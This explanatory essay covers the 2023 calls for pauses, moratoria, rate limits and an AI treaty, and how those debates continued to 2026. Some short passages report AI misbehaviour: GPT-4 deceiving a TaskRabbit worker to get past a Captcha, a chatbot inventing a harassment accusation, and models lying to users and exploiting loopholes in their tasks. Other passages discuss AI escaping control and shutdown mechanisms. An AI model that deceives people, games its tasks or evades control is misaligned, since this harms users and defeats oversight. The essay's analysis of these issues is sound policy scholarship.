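# The 2023 calls for a treaty to slow frontier AI, and the clergy, ethicists, politicians and public who answered them

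## What happened in 2023 and who took part

During 2023, many AI researchers and the heads of several AI companies publicly called for outside limits on the most powerful AI systems. Some wanted a six-month halt. Others wanted governments to agree on a binding treaty and set up a body of inspectors to verify compliance. Hundreds signed a one-sentence warning about human extinction that left open what to do about it. These were separate appeals, though they came within nine months of one another and drew on many of the same people. Ethicists, politicians and a pope joined the debate, and pollsters asked the public what it thought.

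### Models, training and compute

The argument concerned large AI models, above all the language models behind chatbots. Such a model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters. A computer combines these numbers with the text it is given to calculate how likely each possible next word is. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In written testimony to the US Senate, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman called such models "large-scale statistical prediction machines" and compared them to a phone's auto-complete function on a much larger scale, according to the extract in beSpacific's *Senate Judiciary Committee Hearing*.

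Training sets the numbers. The developer starts with random values, has the model guess the next word in a passage, measures how far off the guess was, and shifts every number slightly in the direction that would have improved it. After enough repetitions, over a large share of the text on the internet, the model can summarise reports, write working code and hold a conversation, although no engineer programmed those abilities. In 2023 developers could not reliably predict which new abilities a bigger model would have, or explain how it had arrived at a given answer.

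Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a system. Developers had found that using more compute to train larger models on more data tended to produce more capable systems. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), the nonprofit behind the year's first open letter, therefore treated compute as a good proxy for a system's power in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The proxy is rough because better methods can produce a more capable system with the same compute. But most of the year's proposals include compute because it requires specialised chips and large amounts of electricity, which outsiders can measure.

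OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. By early February some schools had banned it, Microsoft had announced a $10 billion investment in OpenAI, and Google had declared a "code red". GPT-4, a stronger model, followed on 14 March 2023. Perrigo (2023) reported in the TIME article *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* that researchers had sharply cut their estimates of how long it would take to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that surpasses human cognitive ability.

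Some of what alarmed people was already in OpenAI's own documentation, which described how a user could prompt GPT-4 into tricking a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit into solving a Captcha, the puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. The speed of events added to the alarm. OpenAI gave ChatGPT access to outside tools about a month after GPT-4's release, and other developers quickly built Auto-GPT, a program with direct access to the internet and the ability to write source code. In May, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told a Senate hearing about Auto-GPT and about a chatbot that had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment, citing a Washington Post article that did not exist. The chatbot story was about harm from an existing system, and the difference between that kind of worry and worry about future systems recurred throughout the debate that followed.

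### The year in order

- 22 March: FLI dates its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), to this day. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Perrigo reported the letter on 29 March, when it had more than 1,000 names; the count has since reached 31,810.
- 1 May: The New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, had left Google. Hinton argued for slowing development until researchers understood the risks better, according to SiliconANGLE's *Deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google, warns of AI risks* (2023).
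- 16 May: Altman testified before a US Senate subcommittee. He suggested licences for the most capable models and named the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, as a precedent for a global body. The transcript is in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).
- 22 May: Altman and two colleagues, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI far more capable than humans in most domains. They floated a yearly limit on the growth of AI capability and an inspectorate like the IAEA.
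- 30 May: The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released a 22-word statement that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed, by the count of Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*.
- 30 October: A group of forecasters and campaigners publicised an open letter, *Urging an International AI Treaty*, in which they asked governments for limits on training compute and a commission to monitor compliance.
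- 1 and 2 November: The British government hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, the United States and China among them, and the European Union agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), in which they acknowledged a potential for "catastrophic" harm and promised joint research, with no limit on development.
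- 14 December: The Vatican released Francis (2023), *Artificial Intelligence and Peace*, the pope's message for the World Day of Peace. In it he urged a binding international treaty on the development and use of AI, as Zengarini (2023), in *In World Peace Day message, Pope warns of risks of AI*, reported for Vatican News.

The six months that FLI had asked for ended on 22 September without any agreed pause. Altman had told the senators in May that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, so for a while the company was not doing what the letter's signatories wanted stopped. But OpenAI did not commit to the pause FLI had asked for, which was to be public, verifiable and shared by all the main developers, and Altman rejected what he called a "calendar-clock pause".

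FLI nonetheless credited the letter with starting the global conversation about AI risk. Its *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) also cited congressional hearings, emergency meetings at the White House and a tougher draft of the European Union's AI law as signs of the letter's influence. That these events followed the letter is weak evidence that it caused them. ChatGPT had already been in the news for four months when the letter appeared. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the May hearing, had reasons to hold it that were unrelated to FLI. He opened it with a clone of his voice reading a speech that ChatGPT had written, and he named job losses as his biggest nightmare. Marcus, who had signed the letter, was less impressed than its organisers with the six months that followed, and saw "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action".

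### The groups

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic led the work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the time. Their chief executives, Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, met President Biden in May and signed the extinction statement at the end of that month. None of them had signed the March letter, though Altman's name briefly appeared on it. FLI later explained that someone had shared the letter before its embargo ended and that people had maliciously added false names. Other business figures did sign in March, including Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran the AI company Stability AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that leaders at Meta, another large developer, did not sign the May statement.

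The best-known academic researchers involved were Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yann LeCun. Hinton and Bengio signed the extinction statement, but LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, did not. The three had won the prize for the same body of work, so expertise in neural networks evidently did not settle whether they might kill everyone. In a Twitter post reproduced in Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* (2023), Hinton said he had left Google so that he could speak about the dangers "without considering how this impacts Google", and added that the company had acted very responsibly.

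Campaigners wrote most of the texts that the famous people signed. Staff at FLI, which was founded in 2014, wrote the March letter after consulting Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several other nonprofits. Most signatories first saw it when FLI asked them to sign. Dan Hendrycks directed the Center for AI Safety. Tolga Bilge, a master's student in mathematics at the University of Bergen with a strong record in forecasting, led the treaty letter. Some campaigners also held positions at AI companies. The treaty letter's press release, preserved in Content Engine's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* (2023), lists among the signatories Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind scientist who co-founded FLI, and Luke Muehlhauser, a member of Anthropic's board.

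AI ethicists study the harms that AI systems already cause, including discrimination, fraud, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Two of the most prominent in 2023 were the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. FLI cited one of their papers in the first footnote of the pause letter as evidence that AI poses profound risks. Gebru rejected the letter and criticised it for focusing on science fiction and neglecting problems that people already had.

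Pope Francis was the most visible of the clergy, and his interest predated his December message. On 27 March, two days before TIME reported the pause letter, he met technology industry leaders at the Vatican and asked them for "ethical and responsible" development, according to White in *Pope Francis calls for international treaty on artificial intelligence*. The politicians most directly involved were the American senators at the May hearing, particularly Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, whose government convened the Bletchley summit.

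The public figured in the debate mostly through opinion polls. The Center for AI Safety's press release cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future, and Bilge's group cited a survey in nine countries. Both organisations chose figures while advocating a cause, which is a reason to check the polls themselves before relying on them.

### Who counts as non-technical

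Both the people who raised the alarm and those who reacted to it included technical experts and non-technical people. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, the economist Daron Acemoglu, the political scientist Danielle Allen and the philosopher Huw Price signed the first letter. Philosophers, legal scholars and climate scientists were among those who signed the May statement. In early May, Associated Press' *'Godfather of AI' leaves Google, warns of tech's dangers* (2023) described sounding the alarm about AI as a popular pastime, and gave as examples Musk, the linguist Noam Chomsky and Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, who was 99. Some of the letter's sharpest critics had technical training, including Gebru, a computer scientist, and Bender, who works on how computers process language.

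"Non-technical" here means people who neither build AI systems nor study them for a living, including clergy, nearly all politicians, most of the public, and scholars from other fields. Their jobs don't show that they had less to contribute, because only part of the dispute was technical. Engineers can assess whether a model could escape its developers' control, but they have no special training to decide how large a chance of that a society should accept in return for new medicines or cheaper goods. Hawley made a similar point at the Senate hearing when he cited the psychologist Carl Jung's idea that humanity's technical powers had far outrun its moral ability to use them.

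Several participants also questioned who should make decisions about AI, and some doubted their own side's right or ability to do so. FLI, itself unelected, wrote that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wanted people around the world to decide the limits on AI democratically, but admitted that they did not yet know how to design a process for this. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, said "we're not designed for that" when discussing how Congress handles rapid technological change.

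The year left two questions that have to be answered separately: whether governments and companies should agree to slow the development of frontier AI, and who has the standing to call for a slowdown.

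## What the calls asked for: pause, moratorium, rate limit, ceiling and treaty

In 2023 people used a handful of terms for quite different demands. FLI wrote a letter asking AI companies for a six-month pause, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, commenting on it on 29 March, called the same thing a moratorium. Someone can consistently support one of these demands and oppose another, so it helps to define the terms first.

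A pause is a temporary halt that developers adopt themselves, during which they train no systems above a stated level. A moratorium is the same kind of halt, imposed by governments. A rate limit lets development continue but caps how fast compute or capability may grow each year. A compute ceiling sets a fixed maximum on the compute used in any one training run.

A pause, moratorium, rate limit or ceiling describes what would happen to AI development, while a treaty is an agreement that binds states under international law. States could use a treaty to enact a moratorium, rate limit or ceiling, or to do something that wouldn't slow development, such as setting shared rules for labelling AI-made images. Pope Francis, for example, asked for a binding treaty on how people develop and use AI, which is different from asking for a slower pace. Few of the 2023 texts called for both a treaty and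 a slowdown.

### Stopping for six months, or indefinitely

The Future of Life Institute addressed its letter to the laboratories, asking for a verifiable pause of at least six months. If they could not arrange one quickly, it wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium".

Companies and independent experts were to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, under outside audit. Any system that followed them was to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard of proof in a criminal trial. No developer in 2023 could have met that standard for a model whose answers it could not explain, so anyone who took the phrase literally was asking for a pause much longer than six months. But FLI did not make the end of the pause depend on the protocols, so it could end after the minimum six months even if none had been written.

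The threshold at GPT-4 was unclear because the Future of Life Institute worded it in two ways. Its letter referred to systems "more powerful" than GPT-4, but its answers to questions, dated 31 March, referred to models "larger than GPT-4". Size is measured in parameters or compute, while power depends on what the model can do. A developer with a better training method might build a model that outperformed GPT-4 without being larger, and the pause would cover that model only under the letter's wording.

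The Future of Life Institute (FLI) did not ask for a treaty. Three weeks after the letter, its *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) gave governments seven recommendations, each of which a single country could adopt: outside audits, control over access to compute, capable national agencies, liability for harm, measures against leaked models, money for safety research, and standards for AI-generated content (listed in Stein-Perlman, *FLI report*, 2023).

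Later that year Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on pausing among people who all thought AI dangerous. They could not agree on what "pause" meant, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*. They came closest to agreeing on a government ban on models above some threshold, such as GPT-4's training compute, with smaller models left alone or under an ordinary regulator. That would be a moratorium on models above a compute ceiling, which is much stronger than the voluntary halt FLI had asked for first.

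Yudkowsky had argued for two decades that superhuman AI would be deadly, and he declined to sign FLI's letter because it asked for too little. He wrote in TIME that a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but that making superhuman AI safe could take thirty years or more. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armed forces. States would shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips used for training, and track every GPU sold. They would also set a ceiling on the computing power allowed for training and keep lowering it as training methods improved.

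Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a large computing cluster, the members should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear retaliation. In notes added over the next two days, he denied proposing a nuclear first strike. He also conceded to his critics that most international agreements, including those on nuclear non-proliferation, bind only the states that sign them, and that his would be extraordinary in applying to other states as well. As a precedent, he cited Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor.

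Yudkowsky wanted states to act together seven months before the treaty letter appeared. But he wanted them to stop AI development, and he did not expect them to.

### OpenAI's two speed limits

The idea of a rate limit came from OpenAI. In a February 2023 post, before GPT-4 was out, the company suggested that "at some point" the most advanced developers might need to agree to limit how fast the compute used for new models grows. It also favoured independent review before training, public standards for when to stop a training run, and audits before release. It thought major governments should have insight into training runs above a certain scale.

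FLI's letter quoted OpenAI's sentence about compute and answered, "That point is now," which made the two organisations look closer than they were. OpenAI had described developers agreeing among themselves to slower growth in compute, but FLI was asking for a stop. In the same post, OpenAI had written that it was neither possible nor desirable for society to halt this work forever, though it expected developers to need to slow down together at critical moments.

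The proposal in the February text was to limit growth in compute. In May, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever suggested in their OpenAI post on superintelligence that growth in the capability of frontier AI be "limited to a certain rate per year", but they did not name a rate. They offered this as one of two ways to coordinate. The other was for major governments to set up a project that many of the existing efforts would join.

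Replacing compute with capability makes the limit much harder to apply. Compute is a count of arithmetic operations, and a developer can work it out before the run begins:

compute = number of chips × useful operations per chip per second × seconds of training

For example, ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁴ useful operations a second will carry out about 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 100 days. An outsider who knows the number of chips and the electricity bill can check whether that total is roughly right.

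Capability has no agreed unit. If a new model raises the score on one test from 50 to 75 percent and on another from 90 to 92, its capability might be said to have grown by half, by a few percent or by something else, so a limit of "no more than double in a year" has no clear meaning. A developer also can't test a model until at least some of the training is done, and by then the model may already be over the limit. What the model can do keeps changing after that, as Auto-GPT had shown.

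Tests can also miss dangers. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, argued that testing for danger would require a complete list of dangerous scenarios, a complete list of dangerous abilities and a reliable test for each, and that none of these existed. Users had regularly found new abilities in models long after release. Yudkowsky similarly wrote that a laboratory might cross a critical line without noticing.

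Still, OpenAI had a reason to prefer a limit on capability, because capability is what makes a system dangerous. A limit on compute loosens as methods improve. If better algorithms make each unit of compute go twice as far every year (again an illustrative figure), a rule that lets compute double every year lets its useful effect quadruple. OpenAI did not settle on one measure. It proposed setting the threshold for inspection by "capability (or resources like compute)", and it hoped that tracking compute and energy would make the scheme workable. In practice, the May limit would probably have become a limit on compute with some testing added.

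### What the IAEA does, and how far the comparison goes

OpenAI wanted "something like an IAEA" for projects above the threshold. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Most of its inspection powers rest on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and agree to inspection.

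Each of those states declares what nuclear material it has and where it keeps it. Inspectors check the declaration by measuring and sampling the material, sealing containers, installing cameras and swabbing surfaces for traces of undeclared work. If the accounts do not balance, the agency's board can report the state to the UN Security Council, but the agency cannot punish anyone itself.

The comparison between nuclear weapons and frontier AI holds best for their inputs. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are difficult to make and hard to hide in quantity. Frontier AI needs advanced chips from a few manufacturers and a lot of electricity. These inputs also have civilian uses, which a total ban would block, so inspectors have to check how they are used.

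The comparison with nuclear inspections starts to fail over what inspectors would count. The IAEA treats about eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, and that amount stays steady because it depends on physics, whereas the compute needed to reach a given ability falls as algorithms improve. Chips are also harder to inspect than uranium, because the same cluster can forecast weather one week and train a language model the next. To tell the difference, an inspector has to learn something about the calculations, which companies guard as trade secrets. Thieves can also copy a trained model, since it is a file, and monitoring the cluster that trained it would not stop them from using the copy.

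The IAEA also does most of its inspecting in countries without nuclear weapons. The five nuclear-armed states that the nuclear treaty recognises, including the United States and China, kept their arsenals and admit inspectors only to civilian sites they have offered. An AI inspectorate on that model would skip the countries where nearly all frontier AI is built. To be useful, it would have to subject American and Chinese laboratories to a kind of scrutiny that neither government has accepted for its weapons. The nuclear treaty also has gaps. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later.

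OpenAI's version of the International Atomic Energy Agency would have had stronger powers over developers than the original has over reactors, which national regulators license. It could limit how widely a developer deployed a system and set the level of security required. Its scope would have been narrower, because OpenAI wanted it to focus on existential risk, let individual countries decide questions such as what an AI may say, and exempt companies and open-source projects below the threshold from licences and audits. Companies could start by adopting parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could follow.

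Altman and his colleagues at OpenAI described the inspectors in some detail but did not specify the permitted rate of growth, the rule they would check. The IAEA's inspectors, by contrast, verify commitments that states have already made in a treaty.

### Ceilings that states would enforce

The letter that Bilge's group publicised on 30 October is the clearest call for a treaty to restrain AI. The signatories wanted governments to negotiate and ratify an agreement, mainly to prevent the unchecked growth of AI capabilities while keeping the benefits. They proposed four components.

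The proposed treaty would set global thresholds on the compute used to train any model, with a procedure for lowering them as algorithms improve. Yudkowsky also proposed a ceiling that would fall over time, but his proposal included airstrikes to enforce it. The treaty would create a "CERN for AI Safety", named after the European laboratory where physicists from many countries share particle accelerators too expensive for any one country. It would also give countries access to safe models through APIs, which let outside software use a model without holding a copy of it, so that countries would have less reason to race to build their own. An international commission would monitor compliance.

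The group attached no number to the thresholds, which made the letter easier to sign but left open how strict the plan would be. It could stop growth at once if the ceiling were set just above the largest existing model, or restrain nobody for years if the ceiling were a thousand times higher.

Miotti and Wasil, of the campaign group Control AI, wrote a proposal for the governments about to meet at Bletchley. They called for a cap of 10²⁴ operations on any training run, which they described as around the size of ChatGPT. The imaginary cluster of ten thousand chips described above would reach that cap in under twelve days. They also proposed a lower "danger threshold". A developer working between the two limits would need permission from a regulator and would have to show beforehand that its system was safe. Nothing would change below the danger threshold, where they expected the great majority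 of AI work to fall.

Only one institution in the world, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), could operate above the cap. Member states would run it jointly, using closed networks and security clearances. Its scientists would study how to control powerful systems and could build them once they and world leaders had good evidence that it was safe. MAGIC would also maintain a "kill switch", a system to detect an emergency, alert officials, and halt training or withdraw a model already in use. Regulators would rehearse shutdowns in drills and time them.

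Miotti and Wasil also called MAGIC a "CERN for AI", which is confusing because the CERN proposed in the treaty letter was a place to pool expertise, while theirs was a monopoly. The real CERN has no power to forbid others from building accelerators. A monopoly would end the race between companies if every important state joined. It would also put the most powerful systems under a single organisation, so a great deal would depend on who controlled it.

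Miotti and Wasil had little faith that developers would restrain themselves. Anthropic had just published a "responsible scaling policy", under which it would test its models for dangerous abilities as they grew. They objected that such a policy presumes a system is safe until a test shows otherwise, and that Anthropic could set the policy aside if it judged a competitor to be more reckless. Their objection applies equally to a voluntary pause.

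### Two texts that set no limit

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the best-known text of the year, is a single sentence declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It did not call for a pause, moratorium, rate limit, ceiling or treaty. Its stated purpose was to make it easier to talk about the most severe risks and to show how many experts took them seriously. David Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge, had suggested one sentence instead of a longer letter so that more people could agree to it.

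It worked, but the statement did not say what to do. A signatory could want a permanent ban, or more safety research while his company trained its next model as planned. Company leaders' signatures did not commit them to slowing down, whatever their reasons for signing. On the day the statement was released, the Future of Life Institute complained in *FLI on a Statement on AI Risk and Next Steps* (2023) that there had been "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown".

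In October, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and others proposed a new international body that would also leave AI development unrestricted. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) modelled the body on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose scientists assess published climate research for governments. The AI panel would regularly report on the capabilities and risks of AI systems and on when the next technical milestones might arrive.

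At first the body was to be a "purely fact-finding exercise" and to avoid acquiring any power to regulate or make policy. It would respect companies' intellectual property so that they felt comfortable sharing detailed information. Its proposers hoped that a trusted account of the facts would make further cooperation possible. They may be right, but a body designed to stay out of policy cannot itself slow anything down. The climate panel had by then reported for more than thirty years while emissions rose.

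### A run with ten times GPT-4's compute

To see how the proposals differ, suppose that in July 2023 a developer has the chips and money for a training run with ten times the compute of GPT-4, and that each proposal is in force as written.

| Proposal | Who would have to act | What happens to the run |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February | Developers, "at some point" | Goes ahead until they agree on a limit |
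| Future of Life Institute, March | Developers, or governments if they fail | Waits until the pause ends |
| Yudkowsky in TIME, March | States, by agreement and if necessary by force | Never starts, and the cluster shuts down |
| OpenAI, May | Developers or governments, with an inspectorate | Depends on what the model turns out to be able to do |
| Center for AI Safety, May | Nobody in particular | Goes ahead |
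| Miotti and Wasil, October | States | Illegal for the company; only MAGIC could do it |
| Suleyman and colleagues, October | An advisory panel | Goes ahead, and the panel may report on it |
| Treaty letter, October | States, by treaty | Depends on where they set the threshold |

FLI's pause would have done surprisingly little to slow this developer. The letter's six months ended on 22 September, so a run planned for July would have started less than three months late. Even a pause that began in July would have ended in January. Meanwhile the developer could have bought more chips, cleaned its data and tested ideas on small models, making up part of the lost time. The pause would have mattered only if the safety protocols had been written and had some force, or if governments had extended it.

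The rate limit could have been much stricter, though it sounds milder. As an illustration, the compute of the largest training run might grow fourfold a year without restraint, while an agreement permits only a doubling. After three years, compute would be 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times its starting level without the agreement and 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times with it. Reaching 64 times under the agreement would take six years, and every other milestone would also take twice as long.

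If the rate limit had taken effect at GPT-4's release in March 2023, the permitted maximum by July would have been only about a quarter above GPT-4's compute. The planned run, at ten times GPT-4's compute, would become legal after roughly 3.3 years, in the summer of 2026. The developer that was ready in July 2023 would therefore wait three years, compared with a few months under the pause. The rate limit is attractive because it never stops development as a whole, but it most restricts developers who want to make a large jump.

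Nobody could do this calculation under OpenAI's May version. The developer would have to forecast the model's capability, and the inspectorate would have to accept the forecast or use compute as the measure instead.

Miotti and Wasil's cap would prohibit a training run with ten times GPT-4's compute. OpenAI never published how much compute GPT-4 took, but the larger run would exceed the cap as long as GPT-4 used more than a tenth of the permitted amount. GPT-4 itself very probably exceeded the cap, which was set at around the compute used for ChatGPT, an earlier and weaker model. Under the treaty letter, the result would depend on the threshold. A threshold at GPT-4's level would block the run, while one at a hundred times that level would allow it, though the procedure for lowering thresholds might then block the next run.

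### The prohibition of 2025 and later texts

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". Unlike a pause, which expires unless someone renews it, the prohibition would stay in place until both conditions were met, so it shifts the burden to those who want to go ahead.

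FLI did not say who would judge whether scientists had reached a consensus, what share of them would have to agree, or what poll or vote would count as buy-in. The scientific condition alone could keep the ban in place for a very long time, since the field's three Turing Award winners split over the one-sentence warning of 2023. FLI also did not mention a treaty or say who would impose the ban, though a ban in one country would do little about developers in another.

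The ban's scope is also unclear. FLI's preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. This capability threshold has the same problem as OpenAI's May proposal, because nobody can be sure whether a model will cross it until the model exists. Under a narrow reading, the ten-times-GPT-4 run could have proceeded. But the preamble also notes that many leading companies say they aim to build superintelligence, and if a declared goal is enough to make a project "development of superintelligence", the ban would cover most of what those companies do.

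Signature counts for the statement differ by source. The Future of Life Institute reported almost 65,000 by the end of October 2025. In July 2026 the statement's own website showed 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, while the institute's main site showed 134,015 that summer. The 134,015 figure may include signatures from partner campaigns that the statement's site leaves out. The figure of 71,390 is the safer minimum, and it is still more than twice the count for the 2023 pause letter.

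The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026, which appears in Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, repeats the 2025 text's prohibition on superintelligence. However, it requires scientists to agree only that superintelligence "can be done" safely, where the 2025 text has "will be done". This test is easier to pass, because careless people may still control a technology that could be built safely.

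Open calls for a slowdown by international agreement, rare in 2023, have also become more common. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, has drafted the full text of an agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of training, verify compliance and preserve access to current AI applications. In 2026 a group of popular video creators launched Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, whose signatories "call for a global slowdown through international agreements". The Center for AI Safety, which had not asked for a slowdown in its one-sentence statement of 2023, promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

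The demand for an inspectorate has revived separately. In October 2026 Hinton and Bengio joined 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). After several widely publicised cybersecurity incidents, the signatories also wanted AI breaches made public. A regulator could make breaches public without limiting the size of training runs.

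## The argument for slowing by international agreement

Few of the calls for a slower pace set out their reasoning step by step. Put in order, the case for slowing by international agreement has five premises:

1. More capable AI systems may cause a catastrophe.
2. Making them safe takes time that a race does not allow.
3. No company or state can safely slow down alone.
4. Outsiders can check compliance, because large training runs need scarce chips and a lot of power.
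5. A slower world is better than the likely alternative.

The argument depends on all five claims, and people disagreed with different ones. Hassabis thought AI was dangerous enough to sign the extinction statement, but he refused to sign the pause letter because he saw no way to enforce a pause. LeCun did not accept that there was a catastrophe to prevent.

### The danger

Scher and colleagues, who drafted the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's agreement, start from the fact that developers do not program a model's goals and cannot tell how it would act in a situation unlike its training. Models already lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, although developers try to prevent both. The harm is limited in a chatbot, but if a system could outthink its developers, they might discover its faults too late to correct them.

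This shows only that developers cannot rule out a catastrophe, not that one is likely. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully defend their view that developers will fail to solve the problem in time. They argue instead that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would be unacceptable in any other field. That figure comes from opinion surveys. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites data from more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of disaster on that scale. Nobody has a track record in forecasting extinction, so the surveys mostly show that the worry is common among people who know the technology.

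A weaker version of the premise does not require AI to escape human control. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, Bengio wrote that it would be technically wrong to claim GPT-4 would become autonomous. He thought the likely danger was people using such tools maliciously or carelessly.

LeCun and Andrew Ng, founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, rejected the premise in an April 2023 conversation transcribed as *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause*. LeCun pointed out that a person reading eight hours a day would take about 22,000 years to finish a language model's training text, while a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. He concluded that human-level AI was decades away and that planning for its safety was like designing seatbelts before anyone had built a car. He also argued that the urge to dominate belongs to social species such as humans,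 and that engineers could design AI objectives without it. Ng added that an escaped AI would have to outsmart billions of people who did not want it to harm them.

The argument that superintelligence is far off has weakened. By 2025 models were solving hard exam questions and writing a substantial share of the code at some large technology companies. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a 2026 scenario from a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments did not intervene. LeCun's comparison with the teenager is also about how models learn, whereas the danger depends on what they can do once trained. His point about motives is harder to dismiss, but it assumes that engineers can give a system the objectives they choose, which current training methods do not reliably do. A system could also harm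 people without wanting to dominate them, as a side effect of pursuing a goal that takes no account of human survival.

The largest organised rejection came in July 2023 from BCS, Britain's Chartered Institute for IT. More than 1,370 people signed its open letter, which said that "AI is not an existential threat to humanity" and would be a force for good if people got the critical decisions right. *A.I. experts downplay ‘nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords’* (Taylor, 2023) reports that most of them were based in Britain. The signatories, who included the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi, wanted professional standards, a code of conduct, international collaboration and properly funded regulation. The letter gave no argument for its claim about existential risk, so it is useful mainly as evidence that informed people disagreed.

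BCS also argued that a halt would fail because some countries would ignore it and bad actors would gain an advantage. This is consistent with the letter only if AI can be dangerous in the wrong hands without threatening humanity as a whole, which many of the signatories may have believed.

### Time for safety work

Bengio signed the pause letter partly because of competition between companies. He wrote that less cautious companies had gained an advantage since ChatGPT's release, which pushed the rest to lower their standards too. Laws and regulators move slowly, so faster development also left governments further behind.

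Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modeled the value of extra time. In the model, a developer racing at full speed puts half its compute into making AI more capable and 5 percent into safety. A year of safety research at that rate cuts the danger from every later system to about 36 percent of what it would have been. The chance of catastrophe is 80 percent if two countries race, but 27 percent if both first pause for a year and continue only their safety research.

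Gan chose the inputs to illustrate a scenario, so these percentages are not forecasts. The premise holds only if safety research on today's systems keeps protecting people from much stronger ones. LeCun denied this with his seatbelt comparison, and he thought that delaying research would only reduce the knowledge needed to make AI safer. The low figure also assumes that the danger ends everywhere once one country has built an AI that surpasses the best human experts. If the other country carries on and builds its own, the chance of catastrophe is 79 percent even with a two-year pause, compared with 7 percent if it does not.

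Ng preferred to spend more on safety without stopping development. He noted that ChatGPT was much less prone to toxic speech than earlier GPT-3 models, an improvement developers made while building new products. He also saw little use in a six-month break on what he took to be a fifty-year journey. This is a good objection to a six-month pause, but it is weaker if the slowdown is longer or the journey is shorter.

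A short pause might be enough if AI could do the safety research itself. OpenAI once had a team working towards this, and Anthropic has made it a research focus. Scher and colleagues see the idea as circular, because an AI able to solve the problem would already have to be trustworthy, or its developers would need some way to get honest work out of a system they did not trust. They think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, and they want governments to prepare for one lasting decades.

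### Why nobody would stop first

Hassabis said of the pause letter that "you need the whole world to pause, including China", and asked who would have monitored it. Eric Schmidt opposed the pause because it would "simply benefit China" (Prakash, 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause*). Both men objected to a halt by some developers while others carried on, and campaigners for a treaty share that objection.

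The risk to a leader that pauses alone depends on the size of its lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. In Gan's model, the leader has longer, because a follower makes much of its progress by learning from the leader and loses that source of progress once the leader stops. In the model's main example, a follower that is six months behind takes twelve months to catch up. A leader could therefore safely pause alone for a short time, but doing so would use up its lead.

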